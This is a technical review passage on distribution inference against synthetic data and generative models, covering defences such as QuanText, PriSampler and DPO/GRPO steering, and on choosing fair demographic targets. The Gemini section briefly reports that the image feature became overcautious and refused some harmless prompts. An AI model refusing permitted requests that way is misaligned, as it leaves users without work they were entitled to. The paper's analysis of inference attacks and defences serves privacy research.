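Wang and colleagues applied QuanText to 3,000 tweets on five political topics and to sets of 600 conversations between patients and doctors from ChatDoctor. The attacker used a language model to label every released text, then counted the labels. On the tweets, lowering the dilution from 12 to 2 raised the attacker's average error from about one percentage point to ten. It also lowered a utility score from 0.85 to 0.77. The score averages four measures of how closely the released texts resemble the real ones in meaning, variety and features such as length.

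The researchers found no earlier defence for this problem, so they compared QuanText with two ways of generating text with differential privacy. One fine-tunes a language model with noise, and the other repeatedly generates texts and keeps those that resemble the private data according to a noisy vote. The attacker's error was low for both methods and barely changed as ε varied between 1 and 4. At any dilution up to 8, QuanText had a larger attack error and a higher utility score. Releasing a random half of the real texts gave almost no protection, as expected.

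These results show that QuanText can change a proportion while keeping the texts realistic. They are weaker evidence that it stops a determined attacker, because the attacker in the experiments assumed that the proportion in the released texts was the true one. Any method that moved the share by ten points would produce an error of about ten points against such an attacker. The experiments did not test an attacker who calculates the hidden share from correlated attributes, as an outsider can do with the lender's approval rates, although QuanText's main purpose is to prevent this. Labelling the texts with three different language models ranked the defences in a broadly similar order, but all three attacks relied on counting.

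The utility score also doesn't show which legitimate users the protection harms. A researcher who counts the released tweets to learn how many concern abortion gets the same wrong answer as the attacker. QuanText is therefore suitable only if the legitimate users don't need the hidden proportion or anything that depends closely on it.

### What the guarantee is worth

QuanText also has a theoretical guarantee, which would cover attacks of every kind. If α is the outsider's chance of guessing the exact share before the release, the chance afterwards is at most

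α × (γ/k)^m × l,

where m is the number of separate distributions that QuanText chooses and l measures how strongly writing style depends on content. (Wang and colleagues leave l out when they state the limit on the attacker's success, but their theorem on leakage includes it.)

If style is unrelated to content, l is 1. With a single attribute, such as sex in the lender's letters, m is also 1. A dilution of 4 then makes a correct guess at most four times as likely, the same guarantee that four bins give for a table.

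For the tweets, QuanText chooses one distribution of topics, five of stances and five of sentiments, so m = 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. At a dilution of 4, the limit is 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, times the original chance. This guarantees nothing, because a proportion of 3,000 tweets has only 3,001 possible values. Even an outsider with no prior information has a 1 in 3,001 chance of guessing the right one, and certainty would be only 3,001 times better. At a dilution of 2, the lowest the researchers tried, the limit is 2¹¹ = 2,048 times, which would still allow that outsider a 68% chance of naming the exact number of tweets. The real risk may be far lower than these limits, but the theorem can't establish that.

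Listing fewer attributes gives a lower limit, but the rewriting may leave more details that reveal the split. If the lender lists only sex, the language model might turn a man's letter into a woman's but leave his occupation and the lender's decision unchanged, and the outsider could use those details to recover the split. If the lender adds the decision to the list, QuanText also has to choose a distribution of decisions for each sex. With sex at the root of the structure, m rises from 1 to 3, and the limit at a dilution of 4 rises from 4 to 64. Each further attribute that depends on sex adds 2 to m and multiplies that limit by 16.

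The guarantee also assumes that the language model always produces a text with exactly the assigned attributes, and that the phrases it keeps from the original reveal nothing about the secret. If QuanText rewrote a man's letter as a woman's but kept a mention of his prostate, both assumptions would fail. Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee as idealised and say that its assumptions may not hold in practice.

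The style factor l may be an even bigger problem. It is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same style under two different contents, and Wang and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate. The ratio might be small for one letter, but the secret is a property of the whole collection, and small differences multiply over many letters. If a style were 1.1 times as likely in a woman's letter as in a man's, the ratio for 100 letters in that style could reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Rewriting every letter in a uniform style would reduce this risk but would also remove some of the variety that makes the letters useful.

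Attribute privacy, summary statistic privacy and statistic maximal leakage all require the data holder to name the secret in advance. A lender that hides its share of men may still reveal its share of applicants under 25, which a rival may care about more. If the lender later realizes it should have hidden the age split too, it can't withdraw the copies others already have. An older measure, maximal leakage, covers any secret an attacker might want, but in the census experiment a mechanism based on it distorted the data more than quantization did at the same level of leakage about the named secret.

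## Steering a trained model's output to a chosen proportion

The lender could change what its generative model produces instead of editing the records it releases. It would choose a target proportion of men to replace the true 70% in the output, then adjust the training data, the sampling procedure or the finished model until the output matched. An outsider who counted the men in the output would find the target proportion, however many records they drew.

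The lender has to choose the target without regard to the true share, or the target would be a clue to that share. Hu and Pang give every value of an attribute an equal share, such as 50% for each sex. A publicly known figure, such as the share of men among all borrowers, would also work.

A large error in the outsider's estimate does not prove that the defence works, because an outsider can correct errors that follow a pattern. Suppose three lenders with 30%, 50% and 70% men all steer their output to exactly 50%. The outsider's estimates are off by 13.3 points on average and reveal nothing about the true shares. A smaller average error often means that the true share still affects the output, and a larger one can mean the same.

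The simplest way to reach the target is to discard surplus records. If the lender's model generated 700 men and 300 women, the lender could keep all the women and 300 of the men. The overall approval rate would shift too, so it would not give the true share away. Hu and Pang object to the waste. For n independent attributes with two values each, the discarded fraction can reach

1 − 2ⁿ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

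where each p is the share of the smaller group. This is 40% for the lender, 80% if the smaller group makes up 10%, and 64% for two attributes with 30% minorities. Extra table rows are cheap to generate, but diffusion models produce images slowly.

### Rebalancing the training data

The lender could also balance its data before training the model. Under-sampling would remove 4,000 of the 7,000 men at random, and over-sampling would repeat women's records until there were 7,000 of them. Suri and colleagues tested both methods on classifiers in 2022. The table shows how often their shadow-model attack correctly distinguished a 50% share from another share. Guessing would be right half the time. In the last column, the outsider also under-samples the data for the shadow models.

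| Classifier's task and hidden share | No defence | Over-sampling | Under-sampling | Under-sampling, copied by outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records; women | 82.5% | 51.9% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| Smiles in celebrity photographs; women | 85.3% | 53.8% | 53.7% | 64.7% |
| Sex from hand X-rays; younger patients | 99.8% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 50.0% |

Resampling worked well against the ordinary attack and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.2 points. But on the census data, an outsider who copied the procedure regained nearly all of the attack's lost accuracy. The size of the training set is a likely clue to the original proportion. A lender whose 10,000 records are 70% men would have 6,000 left after under-sampling, while one with a balanced file would keep all 10,000, and a model trained on fewer records behaves slightly differently. The lender could remove this clue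 by always training on, say, 2,000 men and 2,000 women, but this would discard even more data.

Suri and colleagues also considered an outsider who already knows some of the people in the original file. For example, the outsider might know 100 men and 100 women who applied to the lender. Under-sampling would keep all 100 women but only about 43 of the men. If the outsider could tell exactly who remained, they could calculate the share of men in the original file as 100/(100 + 43), or 70%. In practice, membership inference was too unreliable. With 100 known people per group, the attack always revealed less than a single real record would have.

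A balanced training set does not guarantee balanced output from a generative model. One of Hu and Pang's diffusion models produced 46.4% men after training on data that was 50% men. In 2026 Huang and colleagues under-sampled ChatDoctor, the collection of medical conversations, with a target of 50% women. In chat-completion mode, the output was within 3.0 percentage points of the target on average. In question-answering mode it was off by 12.7 points, because training in that mode doesn't teach the model to write patients' messages. Resampling also requires access to the original data and a new round of training, which rules it out for some models already in use.

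### Steering a diffusion model as it samples

Hu and Pang's PriSampler (2023) changes the proportion during sampling, without retraining the model. For images, the owner first generates a batch of faces and saves a partly denoised version of each. A classifier labels the finished faces as men or women. A support vector machine then finds a flat boundary that separates the partly denoised versions by those labels.

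To make a new face, PriSampler stops at the same step and changes the noisy image x to

x′ = x + αh,

where h is the direction straight across the boundary and α sets how far to move. A positive α gives a man and a negative α a woman. The sampler then removes the remaining noise as usual. If the owner uses each direction for half of the images, the output should be about 50% men.

Steering age at the same time requires a second direction, h₂, which may partly overlap with the direction for sex, h₁. PriSampler removes the overlap:

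h₂′ = h₂ − (h₂ · h₁)h₁,

where h₁ has length 1. Moving an image along h₂′ should then change the apparent age without changing the sex.

When Hu and Pang steered only sex, the share of men in the output was within 1.8 percentage points of 50% in every test, even for models whose training data was 10% men. Steering two attributes was less precise. A model whose training data was 30% men and 79.4% young people produced 51.0% men and 57.4% young people with one sampler, and 50.5% men and 52.3% young people with another. Hu and Pang suspect that the boundaries did not completely separate age from sex.

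Image quality also fell. Hu and Pang measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and training images and is lower when they are more alike. For the model trained on 30% men, steering the proportion of men raised the FID from 25.6 to 40.0 with one sampler and from 23.3 to 44.4 with the other. Hu and Pang attribute this to reduced variety. Part of the increase may come from the changed proportion itself, because even perfect faces would differ statistically from the training set if half of them were men.

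PriSampler did much better than training with differential privacy, as this comparison on datasets with 30% men shows:

| Training images | Method | FID | Men in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 446.4 | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | PriSampler | 40.0 | 50.4% |
| 50,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 121.6 | 44.0% |
| 50,000 | Differential privacy, ε = 50 | 103.6 | 24.2% |
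| 50,000 | PriSampler | 45.5 | 50.4% |

The private models' shares are unreliable, because a classifier had to label faces that ranged from distorted to unrecognisable. The comparison also leaves out that differential privacy is meant to protect the individuals in the training photographs, which PriSampler does not do.

On tabular data, PriSampler hit every target almost exactly. It gave each of five racial categories 20% of the synthetic census records, although two of them made up less than 1% of the real ones. Hu and Pang trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell only from 79.6% to 78.6%. The largest drop, from 75.8% to 69.3%, came from raising the share of a bank's customers under 30 from the true 17% to 50%.

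Hu and Pang say the results on tables are good because each attribute has its own column, so changing one doesn't affect the others. But if the other columns stay the same, PriSampler has the same weakness as relabelling men as women. An outsider could still calculate the true share from the overall approval rate. Hu and Pang argue that even an outsider who knows about PriSampler couldn't recover the true share, but they did not test such an attack. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats to diffusion models, that countermeasures in this field are still at an early stage.

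### Retraining a language model towards the target

Huang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that owners of language models could change the temperature. Raising it brings the group shares closer together but makes the text less coherent, and an outsider who knew the setting could work out the true share.

In June 2026 the same group proposed changing the model itself after fine-tuning, by adapting two methods that developers normally use to make chatbots more helpful or less harmful. Ideally, the adjusted model would behave exactly like one trained on data with the target share, but the owner would have to train that second model to know what to imitate. Huang and colleagues also see no reason to expect one adjustment to bring every estimator's result to the target. They therefore steered only the estimate that an outsider gets by labelling generated texts.

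Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. If the lender's model wrote too few women's letters, each pair would consist of a preferred letter from a woman and a rejected letter from a man. If y⁺ is the preferred letter and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from the original. Training makes women's letters more probable and men's less so. Huang and colleagues used between 50 and 500 examples, and training took under half an hour on two graphics processors.

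Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) measures each group's share of the model's output at every training step. The model writes a batch of texts, a classifier labels them by group, and the algorithm rewards texts from whichever group is below its target. Suppose a batch from the lender's model has 350 men's letters and 150 women's, and the target is 50%. Each woman's letter gets a reward of 1 and each man's letter gets 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward, 0.3, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.46. Women's letters score about 1.5 and men's −0.65, so the model becomes more likely to write letters like the women's. If women later exceeded 50%, the rewards would switch. Training stops once the share is close enough to the target, which meant within three percentage points in the ChatDoctor experiments. Training took two to five hours, usually on four processors.

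Huang and colleagues compared these methods with under-sampling and temperature on two datasets. On ChatDoctor, the hidden fact was again the share of women (30%, 50% or 70%). On MedCalc-Bench, the set of medical calculations, it was the share that used the kidney formula. The table gives averages for models in chat-completion mode, with the errors and the distance from the target in percentage points.

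| Defence | ChatDoctor: distance from 50% target | ChatDoctor: labelling error | ChatDoctor: word-frequency error | ChatDoctor: answer quality | MedCalc-Bench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 | 37.4% |
| Under-sampling | 3.0 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 | 34.9% |
| Temperature | 7.2 | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 4.3 | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 3.5 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 | 37.0% |

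DPO and GRPO preserved accuracy on medical calculations better than the other two defences. This is good evidence that they do little harm to the model, since fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 17.1% and a harmful defence could have reversed much of that gain. The ChatDoctor quality scores are less informative. They measure how closely an answer resembles a doctor's, and the model scored 0.846 before any fine-tuning, higher than with any of the defences.

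MedCalc-Bench is a weak test of secrecy, because the true shares were all within two points of the 5% target. In question-answering mode, GRPO reduced the labelling error from 20.8 points to 2.0, because the undefended model had used the formula about 25% of the time and moving it towards 5% brought it closer to the true shares. The outsider would still have done better by guessing 5%.

### Clues that survive alignment

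The word-frequency estimator, which uses shadow models, still worked fairly well against DPO and GRPO. Its errors of 6.9 and 8.2 points on ChatDoctor were roughly twice those without a defence, but well below the 13.3 expected from an estimator that learned nothing. Under-sampling raised both estimators' errors to that level. Huang and colleagues had hoped that changing the share of women would change the word frequencies to match. This would happen if the model kept describing women and men in the same words, but alignment can also change those words.

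DPO's outputs may follow a pattern that an outsider could exploit, even though its labelling error of 17.4 points looks like the best result in the table. The outputs were on average only 4.3 points from the 50% target. If every model trained on 30% women had produced more than 50% women, and every model trained on 70% had produced less than 50%, the average labelling error would have been about 17.6 points. The actual error is so close to this that nearly all the models must have overshot the target. An outsider who knew this could take an output with 54% women as a sign that women were a minority in the training data. Huang and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could do this. Their description of the shadow models also doesn't mention alignment, although copying the defence made the attack on under-sampled census models much more accurate.

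Rewording the prompt recovered some of the hidden information. Huang and colleagues had aligned the models using the same prompts the outsider used in the main test. When they switched to four new prompts, the average labelling error was 11.7 points for DPO and 7.6 for GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. With the prompt "Imagine someone explaining their health concerns to ChatDoctor during a consultation", GRPO's error fell to 4.6. An owner could align the model on more varied prompts but can't anticipate all of them.

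Some individual words also remained informative on the new prompts. The frequency of "her" had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of women in the training data before alignment, 0.90 after DPO and 0.92 after GRPO. Other words became less reliable, though an outsider doesn't need every word to be informative. The correlation for "female", for example, fell from 0.80 to 0.15 after GRPO.

Steering two shares at once worked only partly. In another ChatDoctor experiment, digestive disorders made up 12.7% of the conversations and mental disorders 5.1%, and the target was 5% for both. If the model had fully reached the target, the estimate for digestive disorders would have been off by 7.7 points, but it was off by 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. For mental disorders, both methods made the estimate more accurate because the target was almost the same as the true share.

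### Treating groups alike

If a classifier treats men and women the same way, its overall approval rate doesn't depend on how many of each are in the population. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, turns this idea into a defence for classifiers. The owner takes a classifier trained on one mix of people and trains it further on a contrasting mix, with a penalty for unequal error rates. Some of the original data stay in the training set so that the classifier doesn't forget them. Naidu's main result is

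advantage ≤ Δ × W.

Δ is the equalised odds gap, the largest difference between the groups in the rate of correct or mistaken approvals. W measures how much the group shares differ between the two datasets the outsider is trying to tell apart. For the lender, W would be about 0.19 if the outsider were deciding whether the dataset was 70% or 50% men, so a gap of 10 percentage points would limit the advantage to about 0.02.

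However, the proof compares one classifier's approval rates in two populations. In Suri and Evans's game, the outsider must distinguish classifiers trained on different data. Suppose one classifier approves 44% of both men and women, and another approves 40% of both. Each has a gap of zero between men and women, but an outsider who knew which training set led to which rate could tell the classifiers apart with enough queries.

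In Naidu's main tests, the outsider tried to tell which of two groups a classifier had been trained on by comparing its accuracy on each. For an income classifier trained only on men, the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.3 points to 2.5, and accuracy on men fell from 79.6% to 75.7%. Training with differential privacy left the difference between men and women at 13 to 14 points.

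Much of the improvement seems to come from training the classifier on data from the other group. Without any fairness penalty, the same additional training reduced the accuracy difference to 4.2 points. A penalty five times the usual strength cut the equalised odds gap to 1.3 points but widened the accuracy difference to 10.8, and the measured leakage exceeded Naidu's limit in eight of ten runs. When the original training data contained between 50% and 90% men, the accuracy difference was at most 1.6 points even before the defence. These experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether the defence can hide a 70/30 split, especially from the stronger attack that Suri and colleagues used. Naidu acknowledges that attacks based on more than accuracy remain untested.

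Equal approval rates across groups do not hide the group shares in a generative model's output, because anyone could still count the members of each group. They could support a defence that steers those shares, though, because nobody could then infer the original split from the overall approval rate. To prevent all such inferences, the lender would have to equalise incomes, occupations and every other detail across the groups, which would make the synthetic data much less realistic.

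### Released parameters and other attributes

Someone who has a model's parameters can bypass PriSampler by using an ordinary sampler, or undo a temperature change by setting it back to 1. DPO and GRPO change the parameters themselves, so an outsider can't simply switch them off, but traces of the original proportions may remain. Under-sampling probably leaves fewer traces, because the model never trains on the original mix. None of the papers on these defences measured how well an attack on the parameters works against a defended model. Hu and Pang leave such attacks on diffusion models to future work.

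The experiments also didn't measure leakage about attributes that the owner had not chosen to hide. Suppose 10% of the lender's male applicants and 20% of its female applicants are under 25. The true share of under-25s is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. If the lender steers its output to equal numbers of men and women but leaves the ages within each sex unchanged, the share in the output becomes 15%. An outsider who used the output to estimate the share of applicants under 25 would be off by only two points.

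## Rebalancing synthetic data for fairness

A lender can hide its 70/30 gender split by using almost any target that doesn't depend on the true share. If it wants the synthetic data to be fair, it has to justify the target it picks and decide whether to change only the proportions of men and women in the table or also how often each group gets a loan.

### Four candidates for a fair share

**Equal numbers** give a classifier as many examples of women as of men, and this target doesn't require agreement on any real-world statistics. It works less well with many groups. If a table covered eight ethnic groups, each would supply 12.5% of the synthetic records, even a group that made up 0.1% of the real ones. If the real and synthetic files each held 10,000 records, the synthesizer would have to generate 1,250 members of that group from what it had learned about ten real people.

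The general population is a natural demographic target for an image generator asked for "a person". Someone still has to choose which population to use, and that choice affected how skewed some models looked in the audit by Wei and colleagues. The target makes no sense for specialised data, because matching the general population would make half the patients in a synthetic prostate clinic women.

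**The affected population** consists of the people a decision or picture is about, such as loan applicants or working surgeons. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) applies this standard when it criticises image generators for showing surgeons and physicians as white men far more often than workforce figures justify. Respondents to the survey by Sim and colleagues also chose this standard most often for pictures of jobs. It is a poor target for a brochure meant to attract women to engineering, or where past unfairness has shaped the population. If women have stopped applying to the lender because it refuses them so often, the 30% partly reflects the lender's own behaviour.

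**The training data's own shares** suit researchers who want to study that particular file, but they are hard to defend if the file is a poor sample. If the lender had digitised only its business loans, the 70% would reflect which records it digitised rather than who its customers are.

Different standards of fairness can rank the same results in opposite orders. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a comparison of image generators, treats a model that shows 35% of nurses as men as better than models that show 40–42%. Someone who wanted equal numbers of men and women would prefer the model that shows 42%.

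### Gemini and the missing context

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini app a feature that generated images of people. According to *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), the images included racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the feature launched.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The model also became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher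 in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate response.

The mistake was to use roughly the same demographic target for every prompt. Showing equal numbers of men and women is defensible for "a doctor" but false for "a pope", so an image generator needs a target for each kind of request. Many requests fall between these two. A picture of a doctor in 1950 could reasonably follow the profession's make-up at the time or show one of the women who practised then.

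*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with 756 fact-checked test cases. It also proposed a remedy in which a language model recalls or looks up who was present at a historical event and adds this to the prompt. The paper reports that this made the images significantly more accurate while preserving diversity. *Beyond Overcorrection* scores models for both too much diversity and too little.

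Newer products could apply such a remedy themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that can reason about a request and search the web before generating the image. The model could then fit the target to the context, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

An audit of two commercial image generators in January 2026 found no sign of a common demographic target for prompts without any context. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 400 images per prompt with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and classified the faces with software.

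| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Across all the images, 61.5% of the faces were female, so an auditor who pooled the two systems' results would have seen only a mild imbalance. The software also classified about 96% of each system's faces as white. That figure is less certain because Gemini's skin tones were darker and more varied than GPT's, although Balestrio thinks make-up explains part of the difference.

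Neither system produced images with demographic proportions close to equal or to those of the world's population. The audit tested only neutral prompts, so it does not show whether Google has solved the problem with historical images. It also predates ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its successor, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes.

### What equal numbers change at the lender

Suppose the lender releases 10,000 synthetic applications. It can equalise the numbers of men and women, their approval rates, or both.

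| | Real table | Equal numbers | Equal rates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 3,500 | 2,500 | 3,080 | 2,000 |
| Refused men | 3,500 | 2,500 | 3,920 | 3,000 |
| Approved women | 900 | 1,500 | 1,320 | 2,000 |
| Refused women | 2,100 | 3,500 | 1,680 | 3,000 |
| Share of men | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Overall approval rate | 44% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Approval gap | 20 points | 20 points | 0 | 0 |

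Including equal numbers of women and men hides the original split and gives women more weight. Women's share of approved applicants rises from about 20% to 37.5%. If the software company sorts a 1,000-row table into 20 income bands, an average band now has 25 women instead of 15. The typical error in the company's estimate of women's approval rate in a band falls from about 12 percentage points to 9, while the error for men rises from 8 to 10.

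Adding women to the table, like making it longer, can't correct chance errors in the 3,000 real applications, and it leaves the 20-point approval gap unchanged. It also lowers the overall approval rate from 44% to 40%, so someone using the table to plan for the next 10,000 applications would expect 4,000 loans instead of 4,400.

In images, too, generating equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't guarantee that the groups are portrayed equally. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators for the same number of faces from each of 14 racial, ethnic and national categories, using prompts that never mentioned looks. Two models trained on human ratings of attractiveness scored white faces higher than Black faces for every generator. The average differences were 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations, compared with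 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs of real people. These scoring models agree only moderately with human raters and may be racially biased, but a constant bias would have widened the difference in the photographs by the same amount.

### Changing the outcomes

To close the approval gap, the lender has to change the outcomes within each group. The "equal rates" column shows 420 more women and 420 fewer men approved than in reality. It is a false record of the lender's decisions, and an auditor who relied on it would find no difference in approval rates between men and women. Using it as training data means taking a view about how the lender should decide in future.

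Equalizing approval rates for men and women in synthetic data needs justification. If men and women with the same incomes and debts had different chances of approval, the real data contain unfair decisions that a classifier shouldn't learn. If the gap came entirely from differences in income, equal rates would mean approving some women whom the lender would have refused if they were men. *SAFES* (Giddens, Lang and Liu, 2024), a method for making synthetic data both private and fair, focuses on gaps that would disappear after accounting for other relevant factors, such as years of schooling. It treats these gaps as bias to remove, on the assumption that group membership does not itself cause the difference in outcomes.

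The simplest way to equalise the rates is reweighting, which gives each record a weight and leaves its contents alone. For group g and outcome y, the weight is

W(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y),

or how common the combination would be if group and outcome were independent, divided by how common it is. For approved women this is 0.3 × 0.44 / 0.09, or about 1.47. Refused women get 0.80, approved men 0.88 and refused men 1.12. The weighted totals are those in the "equal rates" column. The weights have an effect only if the recipient uses them in training, and they do nothing for secrecy because anyone can still count the rows.

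Conditional sampling can produce any column of the table. The synthesizer takes a group as input and generates the rest of the record to match, so the lender can request 5,000 men and 5,000 women. If the lender can also specify the decision, it can request 2,000 approved women. Their other attributes, such as income, will still resemble those of the women it approved in the past.

Even if two groups have the same average chance of approval, a classifier that uses a cutoff may treat them unequally. Suppose every man in a table has a 40% chance of approval, while half the women have a 10% chance and the other half 70%. Both groups average 40%, but a classifier that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance would approve half the women and none of the men. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, therefore equalise the whole distribution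 of these probabilities, so that a classifier trained on the data should treat the groups equally at any cutoff. The adjustment happens during or after sampling, without retraining the synthesizer, and users can choose how much accuracy to give up. All three researchers work for MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic data software.

Another method changes individual records but limits how far each one can move. Giddens and colleagues use a transformation that keeps the ratio between two groups' outcome rates close to 1:

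|P(y | g₁) / P(y | g₂) − 1| ≤ η.

With η = 0.1, if 40% of women were approved, at most 44% of men could be. The method looks for changes that satisfy this condition while moving the table the smallest total variation distance. It also limits unrealistic edits. In a test on census records, it could not change anyone's education by more than one level. The transformation leaves each person's group unchanged, so the group shares remain visible.

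Data that is fair to each group separately can still be unfair to combinations of groups. Suppose a table has equal numbers of white men, white women, black men and black women, with approval rates of 60%, 20%, 20% and 60%. Men and women both average 40%, and so do black and white people, but white women are approved far less often than white men. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) warns of this problem and recommends keeping the protected column in the data, since a developer needs it to enforce a constraint such as equal rates.

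The most thorough approach removes every connection between the protected attribute and the other columns. This could help when a lender doesn't know what recipients of its data will predict, because a table that is fair for loan decisions may still be unfair for predicting income. But it also removes connections that are true by definition. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind, called FLIP, and acknowledges that it can produce records of "male wives".

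Shuffling the sex column would only make the data appear fair. Approval rates would become equal, and nobody could predict an applicant's recorded sex from the other columns. But the records would still contain typically male and typically female careers, with the old decisions attached, so a classifier trained on them could still refuse real women more often. Hyrup and colleagues designed one of their tests to catch this. It infers each person's sex from the other columns and checks whether the records still cluster by the inferred sex.

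### Fairness and privacy together

Several methods combine these changes with differential privacy, which protects individuals but not group shares. The training data's group shares therefore stay hidden only if the method also sets the shares in the synthetic data to a target.

SAFES first generates a table with differential privacy and then makes that table fairer. The second step never uses the real data, so the data holder can try several fairness settings without weakening the privacy guarantee. Giddens and colleagues found that at suitable values of ε up to 1, the method made census and court records fairer with little loss of usefulness. At very small values, the noise alone made the data look fair because it had destroyed the connection between group and outcome, along with much else.

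They also tested SAFES on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications. The gap is the rate of favourable predictions for women minus the rate for men. For the synthetic data, it is averaged over 15 runs.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.4% | −18.7 points |
| Real, reweighted | 76.0% | −12.7 points |
| Synthetic, reweighted | 61.3% | +3.3 points |
| Synthetic with ε = 5, reweighted | 57.2% | +2.0 points |

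Reweighting the real data removed a third of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The synthetic data came much closer to parity on average, but both synthetic versions were less accurate than a classifier that approved everybody would be, since about 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good credit risks. Such a classifier would also have no gap. The gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly seven points, so some individual classifiers probably still approved one sex considerably more often.

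In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) compared five synthesizers on three sets of student records and concluded that DECAF, a GAN designed for fairness, best balanced fairness and privacy. Their fairness score is 1 minus the average of three measures of how differently a classifier performs for two groups, so a classifier that performs the same for both scores 1.

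| Records | Fairness, real data | Fairness, DECAF | AUC, real data | AUC, DECAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 mathematics students | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 5,550 Open University students | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 21,792 law students | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

On the first two datasets, classifiers trained on DECAF's output did about as well as random guessing, which also treats groups equally. The privacy score has a similar weakness because it partly measures how much the synthetic records differ from the real ones, and useless records can differ greatly. Only the law results show improved fairness from a classifier that still worked reasonably well. DECAF has no formal privacy guarantee. Of the five synthesizers, only PATE-GAN uses differential privacy, and its AUC on the law data was 0.57.

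Liu and colleagues report that corrections such as reweighting improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. On the law records, reweighting raised the fairness score by 21.5% for the CTGAN data and by 5.7% for the real data. But the CTGAN data started from 0.75 and the real data from 0.87, so both reached about 0.91 or 0.92. The correction mostly repaired unfairness that CTGAN had added, and it lowered the AUC only from 0.81 to 0.80.

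FLIP balances the groups during training by sampling the smaller one more often, which makes its members' privacy harder to protect. For the lender, each woman's record would enter training 7/3 times as often as each man's. Privacy loss in this kind of training grows with roughly the square of the sampling rate, so with the same noise a woman would lose about 5.4 times as much privacy as a man. FLIP compensates by limiting the influence of the smaller group's records more tightly, which partly undoes the balancing.

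Hyrup and colleagues tested FLIP on four census datasets. With differential privacy at ε = 3, a classifier that tried to guess people's sex from the other columns had an error rate 68% higher than on real data. An error rate of 25%, for example, would rise to 42%. The AUC for each dataset's usual prediction task fell by about 10%, for example from 0.90 to 0.81. It fell by the same amount without differential privacy, so fairness accounted for nearly all of the drop. Differential privacy did reduce the improvement on the clustering test, from 27% to 21%.

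The researchers argue that comparisons with the original data exaggerate the loss of quality, because the original data are biased. This argument is good when the data record a lender's past decisions, which a fairer classifier should contradict. It is weaker for census incomes, because a classifier that overestimates a woman's income is wrong even if that income is unfairly low.

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Private, Fair, and Balanced Tabular Data Synthesis* (Fazeliasl, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that lets the user set each group's share of the synthetic data. The generator takes the group as an input, and its training penalises mutual information between group and outcome. Using census data that were 67.5% male, it produced tables with 20%, 50% and 80% men. Income classifiers averaged 79.8% accuracy across these tables and one with the original mix, although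 always predicting a low income would be about 75% accurate.

Fazeliasl and colleagues also used the method on COMPAS, a set of US court records, and gave each of eight ethnic groups an equal share. The fairness penalty lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 89.4% to 88.6%. It also lowered the proportion of African-Americans rated high risk from 14.6% to 10.3%, close to the 10.1% for Asians. But the proportion for Native Americans rose from 11.2% to 17.1%, the highest of any group. They report that mutual information fell to 0.00001, but the published proportions imply about 0.004, which means the groups became more alike but not equal.

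The formal privacy in these tests was weak. One part of the mechanism had an ε of 29.35, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than five trillion. Another part added noise to individual columns with an ε of 2.5, but with a 5% allowance for failure. The method can leave the protected attribute without this noise because the user, rather than the generator, supplies it. If the user supplies the real proportions, the output reveals them.

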